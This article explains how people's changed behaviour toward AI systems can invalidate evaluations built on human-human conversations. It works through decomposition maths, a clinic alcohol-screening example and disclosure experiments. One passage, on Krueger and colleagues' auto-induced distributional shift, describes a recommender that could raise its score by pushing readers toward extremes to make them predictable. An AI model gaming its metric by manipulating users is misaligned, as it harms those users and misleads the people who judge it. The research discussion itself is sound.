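# When people behave differently toward AI: checking and correcting evaluations built on human conversations

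## How evaluations came to rest on human conversations

Conversational AI systems are programs that talk with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. They answer customers' questions, interview patients, look up information and keep people company. Before such a system is used, someone has to judge whether it is good enough, usually by running an evaluation. An evaluation consists of a fixed set of test inputs, a rule for scoring the system's response to each one, and a total score.

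People read that total as a forecast. If a bank's chatbot works out what the customer wants in nine test messages out of ten, the bank expects roughly the same with its real customers. The forecast holds only to the extent that the test messages resemble what those customers will type, and very often the test messages come from human-human data, meaning records of conversations between people. The customers in those records assumed that a person was reading, whereas the chatbot's customers may know that they are writing to an AI. If they then write differently, confide more or less, or rely on the answers differently, there is a partner effect, which is a difference in a person's behaviour or judgement when the partner is an AI and not a human. The test data then no longer match the data in use, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, and the score might no longer predict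 how well the chatbot does with real customers.

### What the records look like

Customer service is the clearest case. According to Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, companies typically use transcripts of old chats between customers and staff to develop and evaluate assistants that run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it). One common task is to read a customer's opening message and pick what the customer wants from a fixed list. Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, trained a model for this on 13,000 opening messages from chats between people, each labeled with the customer's intent. They measured accuracy, the share of messages for which the model's label exactly matches the label on record. An ordinary evaluation would set aside some of the same human chats for testing. Zhang and Yu could run a better test because they had 1,357 messages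 that customers had sent to working chatbots, which a company doesn't have before it launches its own.

In mental health, the records are interviews. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection that covers people with and without psychological distress and includes audio, video and long questionnaires. Researchers have used it to build an automated interviewer and to study whether a program can detect distress. People conducted some of the interviews, and an animated interviewer conducted others, either running by itself or controlled by a person in another room. Anyone using a score from this collection should find out which kind of interview it came from.

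Where no records of human conversations exist, researchers can create them by pairing people up. Jönsson and Dahlbäck (1988), in *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend*, describe one such project, which a researcher named Reilly ran in the 1980s. Twenty-six people with no experience of computers had to fill in a form, and typed their questions to an expert they knew was a person, who looked up the answers in a database. Some 58% of what they typed was ill-formed, mostly through misspellings, fragments and omitted words, while their sentence structures varied little. Reilly concluded from these exchanges that a dialogue system should cope with misspellings and fragments first, and that a parser for unusual constructions would be wasted effort for database work. Later question-and-answer collections often pair paid online workers in a similar way. One worker asks about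 a text that he or she cannot see, and the other reads it and answers. The questions are then used as a test, with the human answers as the answer key.

Human conversation can even supply the system's replies. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. Zo searched an index of more than 80 million statement-and-response pairs from public discussion forums and replied with what someone had once said in a similar conversation.

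### Why developers start from people

Before a dialogue system launches, conversations between people are the only ones available. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook for builders of spoken dialogue systems, calls this a vicious circle, because the designer needs to know how people talk to the system in order to build it but can't find out until it exists. The handbook still rates human conversations well above the designer's intuition, which seems fair, since they contain real problems in real people's words.

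A developer could use the logs of an older chatbot instead. In *Wizard of Oz Studies*, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993) doubted that such logs would help much in designing the chatbot's successor, because users adapt to the language of whatever they are talking to.

Human conversations were convenient to use, but much early research also took them as the ideal, and some researchers wanted interfaces so natural that users would forget about the machine. Dahlbäck and colleagues thought this goal was misconceived as well as difficult. They expected people to adjust their speech for a computer, since people already speak differently to children, to foreigners and to people with brain injuries, and even four-year-olds adjust to their listener.

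### Three reasons for a difference

Conversations with an AI can differ from human-human data because of what people believe about the partner, because of how the partner actually replies, or because different people use it or the same people bring it different problems. These causes are easy to confuse, and they require different checks.

Users' beliefs about computers may affect how they phrase what they type. People often phrase a request indirectly to avoid imposing on the listener, and a user who thinks a computer cannot feel imposed upon has less reason to do so. Jönsson and Dahlbäck report a 1987 study by Guindon, Shuldberg and Conner in which 32 graduate students used a statistics package and typed questions to an advisory system that was secretly a person. The students avoided pronouns and produced phrases like "a record of the listing of the names of the features". Their messages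 were closer to formal writing than to typed chat between people in completeness and formality, although the supposed system hardly ever rejected or misunderstood anything. Guindon and colleagues concluded that prior beliefs about the adviser can shape a user's language by themselves. The evidence is limited because they relied on other people's studies for the comparison with human chat and did not report how formal the hidden adviser's own messages were. The students may partly have been copying the adviser's style.

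An automated system's replies can change how people respond to it, regardless of what they believe about machines. Hewitt and Beaver (2020), in *A Case Study of User Communication Styles with Customer Service Agents*, studied a financial company's virtual agent, an automated system that took over routine questions from the live chat staff. If a customer asked for a replacement card, a human agent might type a question (was the card stolen?), while the virtual agent might show two options to click. The customer would then type an answer to the human but click one for the virtual agent.

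Conversation data also depend on who uses a system and what problems they bring to it. Customers had far shorter conversations with the virtual agent than with staff, about 28 words compared with 69, but Hewitt and Beaver point out that the virtual agent may have been getting easier problems. Once a virtual agent handles the easy cases, staff see mostly hard ones, so even human-human conversations recorded after its launch differ from those recorded before. With a chatbot used for fun, people choose whether to use it at all. Brinkman and Grudin note that most people did not frequent the platforms that hosted Zo, and that nobody knows how they would have behaved with it. About a quarter of those who did meet Zo tried it briefly and left.

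These are hard to separate in real records. Of the 27,674 conversations that began with the virtual agent, 8,324 moved on to a human. Those customers wrote about 8 words per turn to the machine and then 12.5 per turn to the person. Self-selection cannot explain the gap, because the same customers wrote to both. But the customer's belief, the style of reply and the clickable options all changed at the handover, and the human had to deal with whatever the machine had not resolved. Hewitt and Beaver also counted consecutive messages to a human as one turn, which makes some of those turns longer.

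The mismatch caused problems in practice. Hewitt and Beaver, who worked for the firm that built the agent, write that agents trained on live chat sometimes showed surprising gaps in understanding once in production, even though the chats came from the company the agent would serve.

### The person behind the curtain

One way out of the vicious circle is a Wizard of Oz study, in which participants believe they are using a computer system while a hidden person, the wizard, reads their messages and produces the replies. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which a man behind a screen operates the Wizard. Researchers were simulating natural-language systems this way by the mid-1970s.

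The best-known early work is Barbara Grosz's 1977 study, part of a project on speech understanding. Grosz collected fifteen dialogues and based the main analysis on four. In two of these, the users knew they were talking to a person, and in the other two they thought they were talking to a computer. The language in the simulated computer dialogues seemed more formal to Grosz, though it was hard to say exactly why. Grosz knew that four dialogues were too few to support firm conclusions. Jönsson and Dahlbäck regretted that so many later researchers reused this material instead of collecting their own.

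The illusion is hard to keep up because people type slowly and make small mistakes, and a computer of that period did neither. Dahlbäck and colleagues therefore gave their wizards menus of ready-made replies, which came to some 2,300 rows of text for a simulated travel agency. For some applications they ran 20 to 40 pilot studies before they were satisfied. Other things are nearly impossible to fake, such as a speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right. The wizard would have to mishear 5% of words at random, so *Design by simulation* advises settling for an occasional deliberate error. Data from such studies are closer to real use than human-human data, but they still reflect somebody's idea of a machine rather than a working one.

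The same trick has another use, which is more valuable for judging whether an evaluation can be trusted. A researcher can put a hidden person behind every conversation and vary only the partner label, which is what a participant is told about the other side, whether or not it is true. Any systematic difference between the groups then comes from belief. Dahlbäck and colleagues gathered 60 dialogues this way, half with users who knew that a person was answering and half with users who thought it was a computer. *User representations of computer systems in human-computer speech interaction* (Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon, 1993) applied the design to speech. Two groups of six people asked a remote "travel agent" about flights, and one group believed that the agent was a computer. The design is sound, although the groups were very small.

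### Cleverbot and the swearing

By 2015 researchers no longer had to simulate a chatbot. In *Real conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hill, Ford and Farreras compared instant messages between people with conversations between people and Cleverbot, a public web chatbot that answers by searching what people said to it in earlier conversations. According to Brinkman and Grudin, the Cleverbot conversations were longer and contained more sexual words, and 80% of them contained profanity, compared with 15% of the conversations between people.

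Brinkman and Grudin read these very large differences as disinhibition, with people dropping their manners once they know that nobody is there. But all three reasons apply at once. People visit Cleverbot to amuse themselves, often by provoking it, and they message their friends for other purposes. Cleverbot also reuses the words of earlier visitors, so some of the rudeness may have started with its replies. Hewitt and Beaver object that the two sets of conversations came from completely unrelated domains. In their own data, customers of one company brought the same sorts of business to both channels, and the little profanity that occurred was almost all aimed at the human staff. They attribute this to the professional setting. A developer of a banking assistant who had used the Cleverbot figures as a forecast would have prepared for far more abuse than the assistant received.

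### The opposing view

While some researchers were cataloguing differences between how people treat computers and how they treat each other, others argued that there should hardly be any. Nass and colleagues (1996) called their position "Computers Are Social Actors" and held that the social rules people follow with each other also apply to computers. Proponents offered an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive, and usually human, so people respond socially to machines by reflex, even if they have experience with computers and don't believe the machines have feelings. If this were true of all social behavior, and the responses were as strong as those toward people, human-human data would be a good guide to how people treat an AI.

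The classic experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught each participant some facts, gave a test, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person asks for the judgment, and the participants treated the computer the same way. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Each group had only ten people.

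Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original script, and found no difference, with 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it, but also suggests that people today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but still expects the theory to hold for language models, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer.

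Even the original result could not have validated an evaluation, because nobody in the study rated a human tutor. It showed that people applied a social rule to a machine, but not whether they applied it as strongly as they would to a person. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared the two directly and found that the answer depended on the behaviour. People were less generous toward machines, but performed their tasks about equally well with either kind of partner.

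## Stating what an evaluation assumes about its users

An evaluation can stay valid even when people behave differently toward an AI. If customers stop writing "please" to a bank's chatbot, and the chatbot understands them as well as before, a score based on earlier chats between humans still holds. The score becomes invalid when people change something it depends on. Writing the score as a sum is the easiest way to see what it depends on.

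### The score as a weighted average

Sort the test messages into types. For each type x, let p(x) be its share of all messages and s(x) the system's success rate on it. The total score is

S = Σ p(x) s(x)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. Suppose a chatbot handles 95% of simple requests correctly but only 60% of complaints. If one message in five is a complaint, it scores 88%. If half of them are, it scores 77.5%, although nobody has touched the chatbot.

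Now write H for conversations with a human partner and A for conversations with an AI. The change in the score is

SA − SH = Σ pA(x) sA(x) − Σ pH(x) sH(x)

To divide this into parts, imagine an in-between case where people send the new mix of messages but the system does as well on each type as it did before. The score would then be Σ pA(x) sH(x). Subtracting this quantity and adding it back leaves the total unchanged, and the terms regroup as

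SA − SH = Σ [pA(x) − pH(x)] sH(x) + Σ pA(x) [sA(x) − sH(x)]

The first sum is the input shift, the part of the change caused by people sending a different mix of messages. The second is the conditional shift, the part caused by the system doing better or worse on messages of the same type.

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a split of this kind in 1955 to compare death rates. It shows how much of the gap between two populations comes from one being older and how much comes from people of the same age dying more often. The calculation needs only the shares and the rates, as *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) points out, so a clinic or a bank could supply them without sharing anyone's conversation. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model's average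 error and calls the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift.

### A clinic that screens for heavy drinking

Suppose a clinic has a tool that reads intake interviews and flags patients who may be drinking heavily. The developers tested it on interviews that a nurse conducted. The clinic now wants an AI to do the interviewing, and will tell patients so. A blood test identifies the heavy drinkers, and the tool's score is the share of them it flags.

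The tool catches 90% of heavy drinkers who mention drinking in the interview, but only 10% of those who don't, perhaps from remarks about poor sleep or a fall.

| Interviewer | Heavy drinkers who mention drinking | Caught if they mention it | Caught if they don't | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| AI, fewer mentions | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| AI, fewer and terser mentions | 50% | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |

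With the nurse, the tool catches 66% of heavy drinkers (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%). If only half of the heavy drinkers mention their drinking to the AI, the figure drops to 50%, a 16-point loss due entirely to input shift. If patients also say less when they do mention it (just "a few beers"), the tool might catch only 75% of the mentions. The figure then falls to 42.5%, and the further 7.5-point loss is due to conditional shift.

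The input shift is large because the tool does much better on patients who mention drinking than on those who don't. If it did equally well on both, a drop in the mention rate would not change its score. Because it catches 90% of the first type and 10% of the second, each percentage-point drop in the mention rate lowers the score by 0.8 points. If the clinic requires the tool to catch at least 60% of heavy drinkers, the mention rate can fall from 70% to no lower than 62.5%.

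An evaluation transfers if its scores or rankings still hold for real users of the AI system, and rankings can fail too. For example, a second tool might rely more on indirect signs and catch 75% of the patients who mention drinking and 35% of those who don't. It would score 63% on the nurse's interviews, lower than the first tool. If only half of the patients mentioned drinking, it would score 55% and the first tool 50%. A clinic with such patients would therefore choose the worse tool if it relied on the nurse's interviews.

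A score can also stay the same when people's behavior changes. Suppose patients find the AI easier to confide in, so that 80% mention their drinking, but they do it so briefly that the tool catches only 80% of the mentions. The total is still 66%, because having more patients mention their drinking adds eight points and missing more of those mentions subtracts eight. If either effect changed in size, the score would change too.

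These figures cover only heavy drinkers. A tool that flagged every patient would catch all of them, so the clinic also needs the same calculation for false alarms among the other patients.

### Choices that change the split

The total change of 23.5 points in the clinic reflects the tool and its patients, but its division into an input shift of 16 points and a conditional shift of 7.5 also depends on how it is calculated. The formula above changes the mix first and the success rates second. In the opposite order, the input shift would be 13 points and the conditional shift 10.5. Kitagawa's two-part version averages the old and new values, which gives 14.5 and 9. Any of these methods is acceptable if the evaluator chooses it beforehand and uses it consistently.

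Sorting the messages into finer types makes a bigger difference. Suppose the tool catches every detailed mention of drinking and half of the terse ones, and that patients' mentions are detailed 80% of the time with the nurse but only 50% of the time with the AI. These rates give exactly the 90% and 75% in the table. If detailed and terse mentions count as separate types, the tool does equally well on each type with either interviewer, and the whole 23.5-point loss counts as input shift.

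The choice of types has practical consequences because input shift and conditional shift need different remedies. An evaluator who knows the new mix can correct for input shift by reweighting the old test results, while conditional shift requires new labelled data from people interacting with the AI. Finer types are therefore useful if someone can sort messages into them reliably and the test data contain enough of each.

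Sorting can't help with messages that people never send to a human. A patient might ask the AI whether a doctor will read the answers, or type "skip" at every question. Nurse interviews contain nothing like that, so sH(x) doesn't exist for these types of message and the formula can't be used. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares success rates only on inputs that are common in both datasets, and counts the unfamiliar ones separately. In its main example, a model trained on West Virginia data to predict who has a job was right 70% of the time there, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data could help. Similar people might have different job prospects in Maryland, in which case the developers would need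 new data or better variables. Or Maryland might have kinds of people who were rare in the West Virginia data, and someone would have to survey them.

An average can also hide which group a drop in accuracy affects. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that is right for 85% of patients in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but it could come from one small group for whom the model has become dangerous. In the clinic, older patients might talk to the AI just as they did to the nurse while younger ones say less, or the reverse.

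### Why the answer key must come from outside the conversation

The example depends on the blood test. Suppose the developers had no blood tests and instead paid doctors to read each transcript and mark the heavy drinkers. The doctors would rarely spot a heavy drinker who never mentions alcohol, so nearly all the silent drinkers would count as non-drinkers and drop out of the calculation. Of the remaining heavy drinkers, the tool would catch 90% with the nurse and, if their answers were no shorter, 90% with the AI. The score would stay the same even though the share of all heavy drinkers the tool caught had fallen from 66% to 50%.

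A suitable blood test measures phosphatidylethanol (PEth), which forms only in the presence of alcohol and, according to *The global epidemiology of alcohol-associated liver disease*, is typically detectable for about two to four weeks. The test often contradicts what patients report. *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease* describes a US study of 279 people with chronic liver disease, 58% of whom under-reported their drinking. Of those who reported light drinking or none, 86% had PEth levels that indicated at least moderate use. Liver patients may have stronger reasons than most to play down their drinking, so these figures are a poor guide to under-reporting in an ordinary clinic.

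People misreport their drinking for various reasons, and a change of interviewer should affect only some of them. *Phosphatidylethanol as an outcome measure in treatment aimed at controlled drinking* mentions poor recall, stigma, uncertainty about what the information will lead to, and the wish to meet a treatment provider's expectations. Some patients exaggerate their drinking to stress how much they need treatment. Forgetting should be much the same whoever asks, but shame and the wish to please might well vary with the interviewer.

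Dentistry has a similar problem with X-rays. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the correct answers came from people who had read the same image as the AI. If a lesion doesn't show up on the image, the dentist and the AI both miss it, and the AI's answer is counted as correct. One commercial platform found 92.3% of the cases that readers of the same X-rays had marked, but in another study the same family of products found only 47.9% of those that showed up on a separate three-dimensional scan. The studies also differed in size and in their patients, so the source of the correct answers may not explain the whole gap.

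Hiding the AI's verdict from the person who makes the answer key prevents incorporation bias, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* defines as the error that arises when the test under study forms part of the standard for judging it. A doctor who sees the tool's flag before making a diagnosis would introduce that bias. But whether or not the flag is hidden, a doctor who has only the transcript can't identify drinkers who don't mention their drinking.

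The clinic must also test everyone, or a random sample. If it ordered blood tests only for patients the tool had flagged, it would never learn about those the tool had missed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the equivalent problem in hiring. Employers observe job performance mainly for the people they hired, so a system's good record on past employees does not show that it would judge rejected applicants correctly.

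Some evaluations need no evidence beyond the transcript. A careful reader can tell from the transcript whether a customer asked for a refund, but needs the company's records to tell whether the customer was entitled to one.

### When putting a system to use changes its own data

The patients in the example changed their behaviour because the clinic brought in an AI. Machine-learning researchers have studied related cases in which a system alters the data it receives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a shift that an algorithm causes by its own predictions or behaviour. If a model that learned to predict crashes from summer data encounters snow, that is an ordinary distribution shift, because the model didn't cause the snow. A crash-warning system causes an auto-induced shift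 when drivers brake in response to its alerts and avoid the crashes it predicted, which is the system's purpose.

Their main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. This changes the mix of readers, which is an input shift. Seeing a false story can also make it seem more credible, so the same reader may click on different things afterwards, which is a conditional shift.

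Krueger and colleagues simulated such a recommender and trained it with and without population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and keeps replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The experiment is good evidence that a training method can amplify this kind of drift. It doesn't show how strong the drift is among real readers, because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would influence readers.

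In all of these cases, the shift begins only after the algorithm does something, but a partner effect can start earlier. A patient who reads "you will now chat with an AI" may decide not to mention their drinking before the AI has produced a word. The shift is still self-induced, in the sense that it results from the clinic using the system, but knowing that the partner is an AI can be enough to cause it. Even if the AI asked the nurse's questions word for word, the patient might disclose less or more than they would to the nurse.

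This affects where to look for the problem. A developer worried about the recommender can examine what it recommends and change how it learns. At the clinic, a close study of the AI's questions might turn up nothing, because the cause could be one line on the welcome screen. Training can also push the recommender toward causing the shift, since its score goes up when its audience becomes predictable, but nothing in the clinic's set-up rewards the tool for making patients secretive. Retraining on the new conversations may restore the score in either case, though repeated retraining causes its own problems.

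Once a conversation is under way, the label and the AI's behaviour affect the user together. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll escalates it, so the same instructions lead to very different conversations. A clinic that tells some patients they are talking to an AI and others that they are talking to a nurse controls what patients hear at the start, but not what follows, since later turns depend on earlier ones. An evaluator should therefore decide whether the claim is about the label alone or about the whole AI interviewer, including its label, questions and replies.

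### What to write down

The nurse's interviews contain pH and sH but not pA or sA, and more interviews of the same kind wouldn't supply the missing two. The records fit "patients mention their drinking" and "patients mention their drinking to nurses" equally well. Mukundan and colleagues argue more generally that further observations of the same kind cannot decide between explanations that agree on everything observed so far. Choosing between them requires a different kind of evidence or an assumption.

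Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Their proposal concerns advanced AI, and a halt would make little sense for a bank's chatbot, but writing the assumptions down takes little effort. The list should include assumptions about users from the start. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a claim about a system's performance includes the conditions under which it was tested, just as a result for a self-driving car covers only certain roads and weather. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, likewise calls for reporting which populations and settings the test represents badly.

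Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes describing both the test and its intended use under five headings (object, population, conditions, outcome and period), then comparing the two descriptions. This helps evaluators notice when the same words cover different things, such as "patient interviews" for interviews by the nurse and by the AI. It also helps to define the ideal study first. Reviewers who use QUADAS-3, a 2026 tool for judging studies of diagnostic tests, must define the ideal trial before they assess any real one, as the University of Bristol explains. In the clinic's ideal trial, the AI would interview the clinic's own patients, who would know that it is an AI, and every patient would have a blood test.

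The owner of an evaluation built on human conversations can list the ways it falls short of that ideal. The owner should note beside each assumption below whether evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open.

1. The system in use is the one that the developers tested, including its instructions and any later updates.
2. The same sorts of people will use it, with the same sorts of problems. An AI interviewer that works at night may attract patients whom the nurse never met.
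3. It makes no difference what users believe about the other side. The entry should give the exact wording that users saw in the test and will see in use.
4. The mix of message types will stay the same, or else the system does about equally well on all of them.
5. Within each type, the system will do as well as before. Terse answers can break this assumption, and so can gaming, which means changing one's answers to get a better result from the system without a matching change in the trait being judged. A patient who learns which words trigger a flag can mention drinking and avoid those words.
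6. Users will not send many messages of kinds that the test data lack.
7. The answer key measures the same thing in both settings, draws on information from outside the conversation where the task requires it, and covers the cases that the system missed.
8. People will act on the system's output as they did in the test. If the clinic's real aim is for patients to drink less, then advice from the AI has to carry as much weight as advice from the nurse.
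9. Behaviour will hold steady for as long as the clinic relies on the score. Patients may treat an AI interviewer differently once the novelty has worn off.
10. Any error in the other nine is too small to change the decision. With a required score of 60%, the clinic's margin is 7.5 percentage points in the share of heavy drinkers who mention their drinking, and only if everything else stays the same.

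## Predicting disclosure: experiments that change only whether the listener is called AI

Before the clinic in the example switches to an AI interviewer, it has to estimate how many heavy drinkers will still disclose their drinking. Disclosure means telling a conversation partner personal, sensitive or task-relevant information about oneself. The clinic can't make this estimate from the nurse's interviews, and the best substitute is a set of experiments in which everyone has much the same conversation and only the partner label (AI or human) differs. The results are mixed, with people feeling freer with a machine in some experiments and telling it less in others.

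### The case that people are franker with a machine

Survey researchers noticed long before chatbots that people report more sensitive information on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer, and *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* treats this as established. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, list abortions, drug use and numbers of sexual partners among the things people report more fully on such forms. They also describe a technique in which an interviewer sits opposite the respondent and asks about drug use, but the respondent writes the answer on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will open the envelope later. They seem to hold back partly because they believe someone is judging them at that moment, and not only because another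 person is present.

An experiment led by the social psychologist Gale Lucas at the University of Southern California extended this idea to AI. In 2014, USC Today announced it as the first evidence that virtual humans can make patients more willing to disclose personal information. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each talked to an animated woman on a screen, who nodded, offered sympathy and asked questions such as where they came from, how easily they got a good night's sleep and what they were most proud of. The researchers randomly told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the conversation, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would choose what the woman said. Regardless of what participants were told, software controlled the woman in some sessions and a hidden person controlled her in others.

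Afterwards, the people who thought they had talked to an AI reported less fear of the interviewer's judgement (16.5 against 18.6 on the questionnaire). They also scored lower on impression management, which means adjusting what one says to look good to the listener (56.3 against 59.8). Whether software or a person was actually in control made no difference to either score.

Researchers usually express such gaps as an effect size, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Gratch and colleagues report 0.75 for fear, but their other statistics imply about 0.39, close to the 0.37 they report for impression management. Both effects are therefore small to medium.

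A clinic would want to know what people said, but Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how people felt about saying it. Other measures from this line of research gave similar results. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who believed they were dealing with a computer also displayed their emotions more intensely, and that raters judged them more willing to disclose.

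The sample is a bigger worry, because Gratch and colleagues analysed only 154 of the 239 participants. They dropped some sessions because the system failed or the hidden operator found out what the participant had been told, but they also dropped everyone who did not believe the label, apparently more than 50 people. Excluding disbelievers makes sense in a test of the effect of belief, but a clinic can't exclude patients who suspect that a nurse is listening in.

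The comparison also favors the AI because the alternative was an unseen stranger watching through a camera, rather than a nurse whom patients can see and may come to trust. One participant who had heard about the colleague said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Lucas told USC Today that the contrast was between "what a person is willing to admit in person versus anonymously". An AI interviewer may offer the same relief only if patients believe that nobody is following the conversation, so a clinic that sends the answers straight to a doctor could lose some of that benefit.

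In an older experiment, *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2006), participants did an online interview for a mock job and were told that the interviewer was either a human or a computer. Participants formed the same impressions and reported the same emotions in both cases, but they made more social displays toward the "human", a difference that questionnaires alone would have missed. Aharoni and Fridlund interpreted this as impression management.

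### Shorter messages for the AI

The opposing evidence is mostly about how much people write. Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in *Nature Health* in May 2026. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), they asked 500 people to write reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read them. Reports for the doctor averaged 255.6 characters, and reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7, about a tenth fewer.

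The missing 27 characters are roughly the length of "and it gets worse at night", a detail that could matter to someone deciding how urgent a headache is. The researchers found the chatbot reports less suitable for judging urgency. They found the same effect among participants who really had the symptoms at the time, so it is less likely to be an artefact of play-acting. However, the University of Würzburg gives a figure only for length, which is a poor guide to usefulness because a report can lose 27 characters of greetings and still contain every symptom.

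Missing details affect how well a medical chatbot performs. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* describes a study in which chatbots did far better when researchers gave them the scenarios directly than when people used them, partly because some users left information out. But participants in the Würzburg experiment wrote their reports without being asked any follow-up questions. A chatbot that asks such questions, like when a headache began, might recover much of what the first message omits.

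People also write less about their own lives when they are told their partner is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German university students swapped answers to eight personal questions with a partner, such as one about their most treasured memory. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by real students and some by a language model, and the researchers labelled the partner as human or AI regardless of the source. Among the 334 students in this comparison, those who saw the AI label wrote about 8% less than those who saw the human label and felt less close to the partner afterwards (3.72 against 4.17 on a scale of nine pictures).

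Kleinert and colleagues also ran the replies through a program that counts words about oneself, emotions and other people, and measured self-disclosure as the share of such words in the text. The share was 34% under either label, but the replies to the "AI" were shorter, so they contained fewer such words in total. The measure is crude because a word count can't distinguish a student describing a bereavement from one describing a birthday party.

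The same project shows that an AI's style can counteract the effect of its label. When all the students believed that their partner was human, those who read the language model's answers disclosed slightly more than those who read a person's. The model's answers were more self-revealing, and students tended to disclose more when their partner did. To predict disclosure to a working AI, an evaluator therefore has to consider both its style and its label.

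*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues, in which 22 adults had two scripted chats about their health, work, social life and goals. Both chats were with the same chatbot, but the researchers introduced it once as "Chatbot D12" and once as Sam, a human research assistant. Here too, people wrote longer answers to the partner introduced as human, and they found that conversation more comforting. But their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions.

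### An imagined consultation

Alsaad and colleagues studied a far more sensitive subject than headaches. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ends with the question of whether they ever see or hear things that others don't. Everyone got the same script, but one group imagined a doctor in the room, another saw a screenshot of a phone chat with a doctor, and another saw a phone chat with a chatbot. Participants then rated how willing they would be to disclose private mental health information and, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine-based agent.

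| Imagined listener | Participants | Willingness to disclose | Agreed it was a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 98 | 4.78 | 3.10 |
| Doctor, by computer | 141 | 4.23 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 134 | 3.85 | 5.92 |

Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people were significantly less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans. That holds only when the chatbot is compared with a doctor seen face to face, a comparison that changes both the listener and whether the conversation happens in person. The fair comparison is between the two phone chats. The gap there was 0.37 points (effect size 0.22), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference).

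The experiment leaves open whether the label matters, though the results lean toward less disclosure to the chatbot. The p-value is corrected for three comparisons, and without that correction it would be about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The data are compatible with anything from a gap of 0.09 points in the chatbot's favour to one of 0.83 points against it.

Alsaad and colleagues found no evidence for their hypothesis that people would feel less inhibited with a chatbot. Average disinhibition scores were 4.76 face to face, 4.52 with the doctor by computer and 4.44 with the chatbot, and none of the differences was significant.

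However, nobody in Alsaad's experiment disclosed anything, and machines can look worse in imagined conversations than in real ones. Zhou and colleagues pooled studies of qualities such as rapport and empathy, and found that machines did much worse than people when participants only imagined the interaction (an effect of −0.71), but about as well when it took place (0.08). They did not make this comparison for disclosure. If the same is true of willingness to disclose, the gap in Alsaad's experiment is larger than it would be in real conversations.

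### Whether people believe the label

Another problem is that the people who imagined chatting with a doctor by computer mostly agreed that they had been dealing with a machine, averaging 5.12 out of 7 (last column of the table). Some may have meant only that the chat took place on a phone. But if many took "Dr. Johnny Doe" for a bot, the fair comparison was largely between two groups who both had a machine in mind, and it would have understated any effect of the label.

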